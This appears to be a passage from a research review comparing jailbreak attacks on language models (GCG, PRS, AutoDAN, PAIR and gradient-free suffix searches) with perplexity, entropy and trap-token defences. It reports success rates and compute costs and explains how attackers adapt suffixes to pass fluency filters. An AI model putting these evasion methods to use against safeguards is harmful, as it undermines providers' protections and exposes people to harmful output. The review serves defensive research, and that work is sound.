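On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that the running sum flagged were attacks, with every alarm inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were ordinary prompts. For the windowed filters, 17% to 46% of flagged prompts had alarms only inside the suffix. The share was lower because 34% to 45% of the prompts they flagged were ordinary and many of their alarms came from windows that straddled the start of the suffix.

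Locating the suffix accurately lets a service cut it out or show it to a reviewer. But these shares, combined with the F1 of 0.82, imply that the detector caught about 85% of the attacks and also flagged about 22% of the ordinary prompts. The best window flagged about 42% of the ordinary prompts. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, a rate of 22% would mean about 220,000 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on real traffic, since Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose ordinary prompts that are hard to tell from attacks. They recommend the detector as a first stage, not as the only check.

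They tested this with LLaMA Guard, Meta's guard model, which takes about half a second per prompt. The test stream had 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, and LLaMA Guard ran only on prompts whose running sum passed a threshold. The threshold with the best F1 avoided 22.3% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 16.7% of calls to the second. Allowing any threshold whose F1 matched the best to two decimal places raised the reductions to 42.2% and 33.8%, compared with 18.2% and 13.5% for the best windows under the same rule.

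The F1 score doesn't show a small loss in detection. The first version of LLaMA Guard caught 85% of the 724 attacks by itself and 82% behind the gate, so it missed about 20 more. The gate is also very loose. It cuts the number of prompts sent to LLaMA Guard by 42.2%, but nearly 10,000 still go through, so more than half of the ordinary prompts must have passed the threshold.

The ordinary prompts in that stream have unusually high perplexity. In a related stress test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues raised the perplexity of the ordinary prompts to about three times that of the attacks. The 15-token window then flagged 99% of the ordinary prompts, while the running sum flagged 18% and still caught 84% of the attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out Finnish and Swahili to avoid extreme tokenizer effects. The bigram filter did worst on Finnish, so the test provides little evidence about the users most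 exposed to false alarms.

### Unfamiliar attacks and adapted attacks

For the main results, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the detector's threshold on the same five kinds of attack they tested it on. They also tested it on each kind using a threshold set on the other four. With the standard slack of zero, the detector's F1 averaged 0.45 to 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windows. Their conclusion that its advantage carries over to unfamiliar attacks holds only for a slack of −0.5, where the detector led by 0.02 to 0.03.

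Some of the drop in F1 from 0.82 comes from the smaller share of attacks in each test. A held-out group has only 100 to 312 attacks, and if each test includes all 1,012 ordinary prompts, precision falls even if the detector works just as well. With 200 attacks, a detector that catches 85% of them and flags 22% of the ordinary prompts has an F1 of about 0.57. This doesn't explain why the detector lost its lead over windowed perplexity, which was tested on the same mix of prompts.

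No attack in the benchmark targets the entropy detector. Some of the GCG suffixes have an extra objective to make LLaMA Guard less likely to flag them, but none has one for keeping the running sum low. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to minimize the shift in entropy. This might be hard, since low entropy leaves few plausible tokens to choose from, but nobody has measured how hard. The failure of Jain and colleagues' adaptive attack is a reason for caution, because AutoDAN (Zhu) overturned that result within months.

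The detector also needs token probabilities, which a company has for its own model but may not get from another company's interface. It covers only suffixes at the end of a user's message, not attacks placed before the request or hidden in documents that the model reads.

### Training the model so that a suffix leaves a trace

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, try to create a trace instead of finding one. They choose 100 trap tokens that are rare in natural text and retrain the model slightly, so that a search for a suffix either stalls or settles on one that contains a trap token. The training adds four terms to the usual objective:

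- Suffixes with a trap token get a lower loss than similar random suffixes, which makes them attractive to a search.
- The loss for trap suffixes must still be high enough that they rarely produce a harmful answer.
- The gradients favour trap tokens, so an attack such as GCG tends to shortlist them.
- With a trap suffix in the prompt, the model gives a harmless reply without refusing, so an attack that only checks for refusal phrases stops too early.

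The last term worked very well against AutoDAN (Liu). On Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, every suffix that the attack counted as a success had produced a harmless reply, and on Vicuna-13B 96% of them had. An attacker who judged the replies properly would notice that they were harmless.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on these three models, using 100 harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 53% to 1%. The abstract gives the final rate as below 0.01%, but the results are reported as fractions, so 0.01 means 1%. A perplexity filter reduced the average only to 36%, and it blocked none of the successful AutoDAN (Liu) or PRS attacks.

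The 1% also depends on an unusual definition, which counts a harmful answer as defended if the suffix contains a trap token. Of the 124 harmful answers, 109 were traceable. If all 124 came from the same 1,500 attempts, the model gave a harmful answer about 8% of the time, which is still far below 53% but about eight times the reported rate.

Of the 109 traceable successes, 91 came from a single attack, which was built to produce suffixes that transfer between models. For the other four attacks combined, 18 of 33 successes were traceable, including 4 of 9 for GCG. Checking a prompt for trap tokens takes a fraction of a millisecond, so a provider could do it before the model answers and block the traceable attacks. But Du and colleagues describe a tracing threshold set at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, so up to a fifth of ordinary texts could exceed it.

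Unlike the entropy detector, this defence has been tested against attackers who know about it. Du and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5-7B and barred it from using some or all of the trap tokens. When all of them were barred, no suffix carried a trace, but none worked, even with up to 4,000 search steps.

The adaptive test used only 25 requests, and GCG had succeeded on only 16% of a similar sample before the retraining. Zero successes in 25 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The test didn't include PRS, which would have been a stronger attack, having succeeded on 94% of requests to the same model without the defence.

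It is also unclear how much the traps help stop attacks. In the same small test, GCG's success stayed at zero when any one or two of the four terms were removed, although the share of suffixes with a trap token fell from 24% to 12% or less. The experiments don't include a control model retrained on ordinary text alone, which would show whether the traps cause GCG to fail.

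## What a fluency limit costs an attacker who plans for it

An attacker who knows about a filter can build it into the search. Critics of the filters say that such an attacker gets nearly the same results with somewhat more computation. Defenders answer that the filter weakens the attack, and that forcing the attacker to use more computation is useful even where it doesn't. Settling this requires measuring the share of successes the attacker loses at a stated limit and the extra computation the search needs. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues measured both in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (ICML 2025).

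The threat model, which sets out what the attacker may do, allows one message and one reply. The attacker can't remove the developer's system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, or write the start of the reply. The attacker knows the filter exactly and may see inside the model, although GCG is the only attack tested that needs that access. A prompt counts as a jailbreak only if the reply is harmful and every stretch of eight tokens in the prompt stays within a limit on bigram perplexity.

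### A filter made of pair counts

The bigram model is a table of counts. Boreiko and colleagues took about a trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models, and counted how often each token followed each other token. Their selection covers web pages, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia-based text, Reddit, the question site Stack Exchange and computer code. The probability of token $b$ after token $a$ is then

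$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b) + 1}{C(a) + V}$$

where $C(a,b)$ is the number of times $b$ followed $a$, $C(a)$ is the number of times $a$ appeared, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Adding one to every count, known as add-one smoothing, stops a pair that never occurred from having zero probability, which would make the perplexity infinite.

Eight tokens contain seven pairs, so the score of a window is

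$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_8) = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(x_i \mid x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The window slides along the prompt one token at a time, and the filter blocks the prompt if any window scores above the limit. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ten million windows of text they had kept out of the counting would pass. About the same share of whole prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training models, passed.

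Longer runs of tokens, up to six, separated attacks from ordinary text less well. Most six-token runs in a new document have never occurred before, even if the document is normal, so the counts are mostly zero for both kinds of text. With pairs of tokens and a window of eight, the limit caught all 95 GCG suffixes used to compare settings.

### How much the limit lets through

The limit is higher than 32,000, the perplexity of uniform guessing over Llama 2's vocabulary, but it still catches GCG suffixes because the bigram model can do far worse than uniform guessing. If a token appeared a billion times in the collection and another token never followed it, the model gives that pair a probability of about one in a billion. A window with several such pairs has a perplexity in the millions.

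A window with only one or two one-in-a-billion pairs can pass. The limit allows an average of 10.55 nats per pair, or about 74 nats across all seven pairs. Two one-in-a-billion pairs use 41 of those, so the other five can still average 6.5 nats each, a probability of about 1 in 650.

The model also ignores everything before the previous token. "Is one of the same time to the end of a" is meaningless, but every pair of adjacent words in it is common in English. To pass this filter, a search therefore only needs each token to be plausible after the one before it, which is a much weaker requirement than readability.

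The suffixes of adapted PRS on Llama-2-7B had a median bigram perplexity of 36,045, only 6% below the limit, compared with about 12 million for the original attack. Llama-2-7B's own perplexity for the adapted suffixes was 56,338, down from 784,487 for the original ones but still worse than uniform guessing. The example that Boreiko and colleagues print is mostly short English words in no sensible order, with a few stray fragments, and anyone reading it would see that something was wrong.

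The limit therefore prohibits only extreme gibberish. It is a fair test of an attacker who wants to get past this particular filter, but a poor guide to attacks whose text must be readable.

### Llama-2-7B with and without the filter

Boreiko and colleagues ran the attacks on 300 HarmBench requests. A judge model scored the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 2,000. The adapted versions of GCG and PRS have the same goal as the originals, but accept only changes that the filter would pass. On Llama-2-7B the success rates were:

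| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 0% | 24% |
| PRS | 82% | 0% | 63% |

The middle column shows that, across all ten models in the study, the filter cut the success rate of the original PRS to zero and that of the original GCG to at most 3%. This confirms the findings of earlier tests of GCG suffixes.

The last column shows that attackers who plan for the filter recover most of the success they lost to it, but GCG does not recover a third of its loss, and PRS does not recover almost a quarter. With 300 requests, these gaps are too large to be chance, so the filter weakens even an attacker who knows all about it, at least on this model. On Llama-3.1-8B the same filter hardly mattered, since PRS's success only fell from 97% to 96%.

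The pair counts may explain the difference. The original PRS attack on Llama-2-7B relied heavily on pairs that never occur in Dolma, which the filter penalizes most. The original attack on Llama-3.1-8B already used more common pairs, so it had to change less to pass the filter. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the newer model against gibberish inputs, which would have pushed the search towards more natural text even without a filter.

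The counts also show that adapted GCG on Llama-2-7B used pairs typical of Reddit much more than Dolma as a whole does, and that on most of the other models both attacks relied on pairs from computer code. A service that never receives code could leave code out of its counts to deny attackers some of these pairs. That would cause more false alarms for anyone who pastes in a snippet, and the study didn't try it.

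### The same recovery in other tests

Other groups have found that planning for the filter restores most of an attack's success. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested indirect prompt injection on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out an instruction hidden in what a tool returns. This is easier to score than a jailbreak, because the agent either takes the harmful action or doesn't.

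Their filter scored the whole tool response with the agent's own model. They set the cutoff at the highest perplexity among the responses with a hidden instruction and no optimized string, so all of those passed. When they added GCG strings, the filter caught 65% of the attacks. When they used AutoDAN (Zhu) instead, it caught 1%. The success rates with the filter in place, over 100 test cases, were:

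| Agent | Hidden instruction alone, no filter | With a GCG string, filter on | With an AutoDAN (Zhu) string, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | 24% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% | 22% | 61% |

On the Vicuna agent, an attacker who added gibberish without planning for the perplexity filter did worse than one who added nothing, because a plain hidden instruction passes this filter. Strings adapted to the filter did better than both, with no obvious sacrifice by the attacker. The test is lenient on the attacker in one respect, since the filter averages its score over a long tool response, which dilutes the string's effect. Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how many harmless responses the filter would block.

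Turbal and colleagues tested their attack with and without its perplexity penalty. Against Llama-3-8B behind a self-perplexity filter, the attack succeeded on 85% of HarmBench requests with the penalty and 17% without it. The prompts' average self-perplexity was 78 with the penalty and 949 without it. Because the comparison covers only filtered attacks, it measures the benefit of planning for the filter but not how much the penalty itself reduced success.

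### A tighter limit

A defender could respond by lowering the limit. Boreiko and colleagues tried this on the first 50 HarmBench requests, with three runs at each setting. When the limit let through only 95% of natural text, PRS could hardly get above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B.

This is the filters' best result in the study, but it requires rejecting about one ordinary text in twenty, which Boreiko and colleagues say might be unacceptable in practice. The rejection rate could be higher for some users. The study set the limits on eight-token windows. Whole Alpaca prompts passed at much the same rates, but they average about 30 tokens, and a long document has many more windows that could fail. The filter also rejects some languages far more often than English, even at the looser limit.

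There are two reasons to be careful with the 25%. The first is that it comes from Llama-2-7B, the hardest model in the Llama family for PRS in these tests. The second is that Boreiko and colleagues also took suffixes they had optimized on that model under various limits and sent them to six larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Success rates stayed high across the limits on most of these models and were lowest on Llama-3.1-405B. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a sign that a perplexity check by the provider could improve safety with little effect on users. It looks more like evidence for the opposite, because a strict limit has not protected a larger model if suffixes that satisfy the limit still work on it.

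The 25% also depends on how good the search is. Boreiko and colleagues note that current attacks struggle on the source model under tight limits, and they leave developing a better attack to future research.

### The compute bill

Boreiko and colleagues count floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. One pass of a model over a text takes about

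$$2 \times \text{tokens} \times \text{parameters}$$

operations, and computing a gradient takes about twice as many again. The total covers everything an attack runs, including any helper models. It has the advantage of not depending on which hardware the attacker owns.

They used it to compare their bigram filter with windowed self-perplexity, again with PRS on Llama-2-7B and 50 requests. They set each filter's limit to pass 99.9% of ordinary text and adapted PRS to each filter separately.

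| Filter | Success rate | Median operations | Relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 | 1 |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 | 1.5 |
| Windowed self-perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10^17 | 6.8 |

The two filters reduced the attacker's successes by the same share, but the search took more than four times as much compute with the self-perplexity filter as with the bigram filter. PRS proposes random changes, and many of them fail the filter. A bigram score is a table lookup, so the attacker can reject a bad candidate with almost no compute and run the model only on the rest. With self-perplexity, the model has to process a candidate before the attacker knows whether it passes. If one candidate in five passed, the attacker would need five model runs for each useful trial.

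The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Boreiko and colleagues saved computation by stopping the search against self-perplexity much earlier than the others. A longer search would have used more computation and might also have succeeded more often, so both the 62% and the 2.3 × 10^17 could be too low. The equal success rates are also somewhat coincidental, since each represents 31 requests out of 50, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 74%.

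They also report 62% against a filter on the whole prompt, but they didn't attack that filter directly. They reused the prompts from the windowed test, and all of them passed.

PRS starts from a template that a person wrote, and the operation count leaves out that work. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that developers are likely to patch ready-made templates, which would shorten their useful life. The omission makes PRS look too efficient compared with an attack that starts from nothing, but it matters less here because every row uses the same attack.

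With or without a filter, the median search would cost about $2 or less if a GPU rents for $3 an hour. A current data-centre GPU can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. At a tenth of that speed, the search would take about 6 minutes with no filter, 9 minutes with the bigram filter and 39 minutes with self-perplexity.

### Whether a higher cost is a defence

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that self-perplexity gives a false sense of security. The attacker eventually reaches the same success rate against either filter, so the one that takes more computation makes the model no safer. But researchers test defences on fixed computing budgets, and a team that ran out before its attack succeeded would report that the model was robust when the attack was only slow. Boreiko and colleagues call this security by obscurity, and avoiding it is one of their main reasons for using pair counts.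 If attacks under the standard test take little computation, researchers can find weaknesses and developers can fix them.

Jain and colleagues propose limiting how many times an attacker can run the model, and they count forcing attackers to use more computation as a defence in itself. Research on image classifiers instead limits how much the attacker may change each picture, so that the result looks normal to a person. Jain and colleagues see little value in making attacks on chatbots invisible, because nobody inspects the prompts. They also ask whether someone could prove that any attack on a given defence needs a minimum amount of computation, which would guarantee a level of safety. Encryption offers something similar, although it rests mostly on decades of failed attempts to break it rather than on proof.

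Boreiko and colleagues mention a precedent from image classifiers that supports either side. One defence, published in 2022, was still unbroken when they wrote, though two later analyses hinted that it was insecure and that attacking it just took too much computation. Boreiko and colleagues would see that as a weakness that a more efficient attack could exploit, but a company that had to protect a product in 2022 might have been glad to have the defence.

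The disagreement is therefore partly about goals, since people comparing models need attacks to be easy to run, while people running a service want them to be hard. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacking and defending language models is making no progress, claims that evaluation is already harder than it was for earlier kinds of model. A defence that slows down every test makes evaluation harder still, even if it helps the company that uses it.

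The size of the increase also supports Boreiko and colleagues. Jain and colleagues had in mind that attacks on language models take five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Self-perplexity adds only a factor of seven. That might deter someone who wants to optimize thousands of separate suffixes, but hardly someone who wants one answer. An attacker whose suffix works on many requests does the extra computation only once.

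Commercial models don't necessarily cost much more to attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind estimates that an attacker could create a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. A perplexity filter didn't make the best attack more expensive, because that attack writes readable text. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter set to a 1% false positive rate.

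DeepMind nevertheless sees value in making attacks harder by combining several defences. It expects safety training and outside checks together to force attackers "towards potentially more detectable or resource-intensive methods". The evidence is from one scenario, in which an attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against the retrained Gemini 2.5 alone, 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with an added warning in the prompt, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. None of these defences was a perplexity filter, but the argument would also apply to one if it pushed attackers from gibberish to a form that another defence catches.

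The same tests support the worry about false security. DeepMind ran three attacks against eight defences, each in its original form and in a form adapted to the defence. The adapted attack did worse in eight of the 24 cases, even though it was designed with knowledge of the defence. The researchers suspect something like gradient obfuscation, a problem known from image classifiers, in which a defence spoils the signal that guides the search but leaves the model just as vulnerable. The usual check is to also try attacks optimized on the undefended model.

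That check is useful for any defence whose main evidence is a search that got stuck, such as the trap tokens of Du and colleagues. *Snare* (2026) concludes from their larger search budgets that further steps mainly added computation. That result would be the same whether the model had become safe or had become hard to search.

### Why the 2023 result came out differently

Jain and colleagues found that adding a perplexity term to GCG ruined the attack, even on models that were easy to jailbreak. Two years later, Boreiko and colleagues got past a perplexity filter on models that refuse much more firmly. They say that the 2023 experiment created a false sense of security because its attack was weak. But the search method isn't the only difference between the two experiments that matters.

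Neither the models nor the scoring can explain the change. Llama-2-7B should have been the harder target, which makes the newer result more impressive. Jain and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which tends to overstate how well an attack works.

A lack of computation is also an unlikely cause. The 2023 budget was 513,000 model evaluations, or roughly 3.6 × 10^17 operations with prompts of about 50 tokens and models of 7 billion parameters. That is more than the median search against self-perplexity used in 2025. The estimate is rough, but the true figure would have to be several times lower for the 2023 budget to be small compared with the budgets that worked against the bigram filter.

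The way each search treated perplexity probably mattered. Jain and colleagues added it to the loss as a penalty, which favors smoother text even when the text would already pass the filter, and this weakens the attack. Boreiko and colleagues used a hard limit. Every candidate under 38,276 was equally acceptable, so below that limit the search could optimize only for making the model comply, which fits with the adapted suffixes' median perplexity of 36,045. GCG also benefited from the hard limit. Although it has no hand-written template, it kept two thirds of its successes on Llama-2-7B, and its success rate fell only from 70% to 60% on Vicuna-13B.

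The two studies also set very different limits. The windowed filter of Jain and colleagues blocked 8.9% of ordinary prompts, while the main limit of Boreiko and colleagues blocks about 0.1% of natural text. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened theirs to block 5%, closer to the Jain filter, the success rate of their strongest attack fell to about 25% on Llama-2-7B. The results therefore conflict less than the studies' conclusions suggest, because Jain and colleagues tested a strict filter and Boreiko and colleagues mostly tested a lenient one.

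The two studies used different kinds of perplexity, and neither ran PRS against the 2023 cutoffs. A filter using those cutoffs would have the best chance of stopping an attacker who plans for it.

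## What gradients add when the text must be readable

An attacker who plans for a perplexity filter has to search among probable strings, which may make gradients less useful. GCG uses the gradient to cut a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens down to a shortlist. If the filter already rules out nearly all of those tokens, the shortlist saves much less work.

Whether gradients help produce readable attacks affects who can attack a model, because computing gradients requires the model's parameters, and most companies keep those of their best chatbots private. If readable attacks work just as well without gradients, that secrecy protects a chatbot less than GCG's reliance on gradients suggests. In that case, gradients might give an advantage that a perplexity filter removes by forcing the text to be readable, or they might never have given much of one.

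### Counting readable strings

A rough count shows why readability might make gradients dispensable. The figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Twenty free tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow $32{,}000^{20}$, or about 10^90, different suffixes. Suppose that in readable text only about 20 tokens are plausible at each position. A suffix of $n$ tokens then allows $20^n$ strings, and the length that matches the gibberish suffix is

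$$n = 20 \times \frac{\log 32{,}000}{\log 20} \approx 69$$

So a readable suffix of about 70 tokens, or a few sentences, gives the attacker as many options as 20 tokens of gibberish.

Each step of the search also gets easier. An attacker who writes from left to right can run the model once for each of the 20 plausible tokens and keep the best. Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three runs, and the attacker needs one more run to check the top-ranked token. Even a perfect gradient would therefore only reduce 20 runs to 4, compared with 32,000 to 4 if the whole vocabulary were available.

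| Plausible tokens per position | Suffix length that allows 10^90 strings | Most that a perfect gradient could save per position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 70 | 5-fold |
| 100 | about 45 | 25-fold |
| 1,000 | about 30 | 250-fold |
| 32,000 | 20 | 8,000-fold |

The figure of 20 is a little low. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) kept only the tokens that were plausible after a harmful request according to a model, leaving 30 to 99. With that many candidates, a perfect gradient would shorten the search at most about 25-fold.

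A bigger weakness of the count is that it includes all strings, not just the ones that work. A GCG run tests at most a few hundred thousand of its 10^90 possible suffixes, so the size of the space hardly limits it. Success depends on how common working strings are and how easily the search can move towards them. AutoDAN (Zhu) did well in a far smaller space than GCG's. It typically reached its highest success rate within 50 tokens, and there are only about 10^54 strings of that length at a perplexity of 12, the level of its Vicuna suffixes.

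The 20 choices per position are also not independent, because changing an early word can make every later word implausible. The count therefore describes a search that writes from left to right without going back, which can get stuck with a poor beginning.

### Choosing among readable tokens

A gradient can still help an attacker choose between readable options. At the start of a sentence, hundreds or even thousands of tokens may be plausible, and the lower rows of the table apply. AutoDAN (Zhu) therefore adds the gradient to each token's log-probability when it makes its shortlist. In the example where Zhu and colleagues found the shortlist based on the gradient alone nearly unreadable, a shortlist based only on readability did little for the jailbreak. Only combining the two gave candidates that were readable and also helped the jailbreak. They also found that giving the gradient more weight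 can raise the success rate, though it may make the text less readable.

But this is weaker evidence for gradients than it seems, because only the first of the attack's two stages uses them. In the second stage, the attack runs the model on every shortlisted token and compares the probabilities of the compliant opening, which requires only log-probability access. The second stage also adapts the choice of token to the context. In another illustration by Zhu and colleagues, the jailbreak goal displaced four of the five most readable tokens where many were plausible, but only one of five where few were. And since the shortlist holds several hundred tokens, if a position had 20 plausible ones, the attack would probably test most of them regardless of the gradient.

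The ranking that the gradient provides is also inaccurate. If $x$ is the current token, $v$ a possible replacement, and $e_x$ and $e_v$ the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, the gradient estimates the loss after the swap as

$$\mathcal{L}(v) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot(e_v - e_x)$$

GCG shortlists replacement tokens by using the gradient to make a linear estimate of how much each swap would change the loss. This estimate ignores a remainder that depends on the distance between the embeddings of the old and new tokens. *Faster-GCG* (2024) points out that the shortlist can therefore leave out the tokens that would lower the loss most, and that GCG compensates by testing many candidates.

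Plausible words for the same slot often resemble each other, so the gradient's estimate might be better among readable tokens than across the whole vocabulary. This would help the gradient in the setting where, by the counting argument, it matters least.

### Five attacks under one filter

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al.) provides the broadest comparison of attacks with and without gradients, covering five attacks on ten open models. One of the attacks, PAIR (Chao et al., 2023), uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target's replies. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

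| Attack | Access to the target | Human-written starting text | No filter | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Log-probability access | Template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient access | None | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | Log-probability access | Known jailbreaks | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Text-only access | Instructions for the second model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Log-probability access | None | 10% | 10% |

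Under a fluency limit, GCG's lead over PAIR shrinks from 15 points to 11, which suggests that the limit removes about a quarter of the benefit of gradients.

GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models, both with the filter and without it, but nearly three quarters of its total lead came from the two Llama 2 models and Vicuna-13B. On the other seven models, which are mostly newer, GCG led by an average of about 6 points without the filter and about 4 with it. It did poorly on several of these, including Llama-3.1-8B, where its success rate was 10% without a filter.

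GCG and PAIR also differ in almost every respect, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of gradients alone. PAIR rewrites the whole request and has no access to token probabilities. BEAST is a closer match for GCG because it also appends a suffix to the plain request, and GCG's lead over it falls from 18 points without the filter to 14 with it. But BEAST uses only probable tokens whether or not there is a filter, so this constraint lowers its success rate in both columns.

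PRS, which uses no gradients, led GCG by 61 points without a filter and by 58 points with one. So gradients were not the main source of attack success, even when any gibberish was allowed. But an unknown part of PRS's lead comes from its template. Testing GCG with the same template, or PRS without it, would show how much.

The filter in this study is also a poor test of readability, since a string of common word pairs can pass it without making sense. GCG's 24% is therefore the success rate of less extreme gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks which search token by token beat attacks that aim for fluent text, even under the filter. PRS and GCG both search token by token, so this conclusion does not settle what gradients add.

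### An attack that replaces the gradient with a language model

Turbal and colleagues ran a stricter test, which appeared at ICML in 2026. Like GCG, their attack repeatedly tests replacement tokens and keeps the best, but it takes its candidates from a diffusion language model instead of a gradient. Such a model fills in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, so it tends to propose tokens that fit. The attack needs access to the target model's log-probabilities.

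The experiments used 48 harmful requests and limited each attack to an hour. The filter rejected any prompt whose self-perplexity was above the 90th percentile for ordinary prompts.

| Model | Plain request, no filter | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | Diffusion-guided attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4% | 69% | 0% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 77% | 0% | 100% |
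| Llama-3-70B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 71% |

The filter didn't lower the new attack's success rate on any model. The Qwen row is the most useful for comparing the two attacks, because GCG did no better than the plain request on the Llama models even without a filter, and Mistral answered half of the plain requests. On Qwen, GCG succeeded on 69% of requests without the filter and none with it, while the new attack succeeded on 98% in both cases.

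This shows that a readable attack can succeed without gradients, on some models nearly every time. It doesn't show that gradients would have added nothing, because the comparison favours the new attack in several ways. The GCG baseline wasn't adapted to the filter, whereas the new attack's loss includes a perplexity penalty. In other work, versions of GCG adapted to a filter have kept a good part of their success, though against looser cutoffs.

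The target models were also quantized, which means their parameters were stored with less precision to save memory. GCG succeeded on 25% of requests against the unquantized Llama-3-8B, compared with none against the quantized version. Turbal and colleagues suspect that quantization makes the gradient's estimates worse. They also note that GCG may need more than the hour they allowed.

The new attack also has extra selection steps. After its first success it keeps searching, collects several working prompts, has a judge model score the replies, and uses another model to pick one prompt. Turbal and colleagues compared five ways of picking the final prompt on Llama-3-8B and got success rates between 83% and 92%, so the choice of selector mattered little. But every version still chose from a pool of scored prompts, while the GCG runs followed GCG's own procedure.

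In one of their side experiments, they replaced the best-scoring candidate with a random one at each step. The attack had always produced the exact opening it was aiming for, but after this change it never did. The attack therefore depends heavily on measuring each candidate's loss, which it can do with log-probabilities and without gradients.

### Readable suffixes from ordinary model runs

Li and Liu, whose study NeurIPS accepted for 2026, also searched for readable suffixes without gradients. They score each candidate token by how far it closes the gap between the model's tendency to open with a refusal and its tendency to open by agreeing. They ran the search on the smallest model in each of three families and then used the suffixes on 13 models, some as large as 72 billion parameters. An attack counted as a success if any of eight suffixes worked. For comparison they prepared eight GCG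 suffixes and eight strings of random characters. The results on AdvBench, averaged over the 13 models, were:

| Suffixes | No filter | Perplexity filter on the prompt | Guard model on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Li and Liu's search | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The perplexity filter blocked almost all of the GCG attacks but few of the readable ones. The random characters passed because the filter averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, with a cutoff of 1,000. A prompt can therefore pass the filter without being readable.

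The guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, checked only the chatbot's reply. Its block rate was 52% to 56% for all three kinds of suffix, and it cut the success rate of each by roughly 50 to 60 percentage points. Li and Liu explain that it responds to the harmful content, not the style of the prompt. When a defence checks the reply, it therefore matters much less whether the attacker had gradients or wrote readable text. The readable suffixes still kept about 23% of their successes, compared with 13% for GCG. Li and Liu attribute this to the variety among their eight suffixes, which tend to fail on different requests.

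In this study, GCG's gradients brought almost no benefit when the attacker had a single suffix. Li and Liu added a short agreeable phrase after each suffix, and this phrase accounted for most of the attacks' success. Their results for the 13 models average 35% for the phrase alone, 35% for the phrase after a GCG suffix and 33% for the phrase after random characters. But the GCG suffixes were optimized on small models and then tried on larger ones, which is harder than attacking the models they were optimized on.

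The gradient-free search also took about a seventeenth of the computation. Finding eight suffixes for a model family needed the equivalent of about 26,000 runs of the model, compared with about 450,000 for the GCG suffixes.

Li and Liu also tested whether guidance matters when all the candidates are plausible. They measured how much one token narrowed the gap between the logits for refusing and agreeing. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

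| Model family | Token chosen by score | Token chosen at random from the same plausible set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Gemma | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen | +4.8 | −0.9 |

On Gemma and Qwen, a random plausible token made a refusal more likely, so a search for readable text needs some signal about which tokens help, as Zhu and colleagues argue. Here, ordinary runs of the model supplied that signal, which took little compute because there were at most 99 candidates.

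Gradient-free attackers may still need more access than a company gives them. Li and Liu's search uses the scores of all possible next tokens. If an interface returned only the top 20, the search would choose the same first token on at most 18% of prompts. Their finished suffixes succeeded on 5.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, compared with 4.0% for the agreeable phrase alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies by Boreiko, Turbal and their colleagues used open models from 2023 and 2024, and Li and Liu's newest targets date from 2025, so these results don't show how the attacks would fare against the chatbots of 2026.

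### Replacing the gradient with chance

The comparisons so far are between complete attacks. A more direct test is to remove only the gradient from GCG, so that it tries random swaps and still keeps the best one. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) did this for prompt injection in *May I have your Attention?* to find out why GCG fails against SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. The searches with and without the gradient had the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates per step.

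The two searches performed almost identically on average. In three versions of the comparison, the mean difference between them was 0.7, −0.1 and −0.2, with standard deviations of 8.4, 3.5 and 2.5, and their average loss curves nearly coincided. Individual runs differed a great deal, but neither search had a consistent advantage. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the gradient of GCG's usual loss does not significantly help the search.

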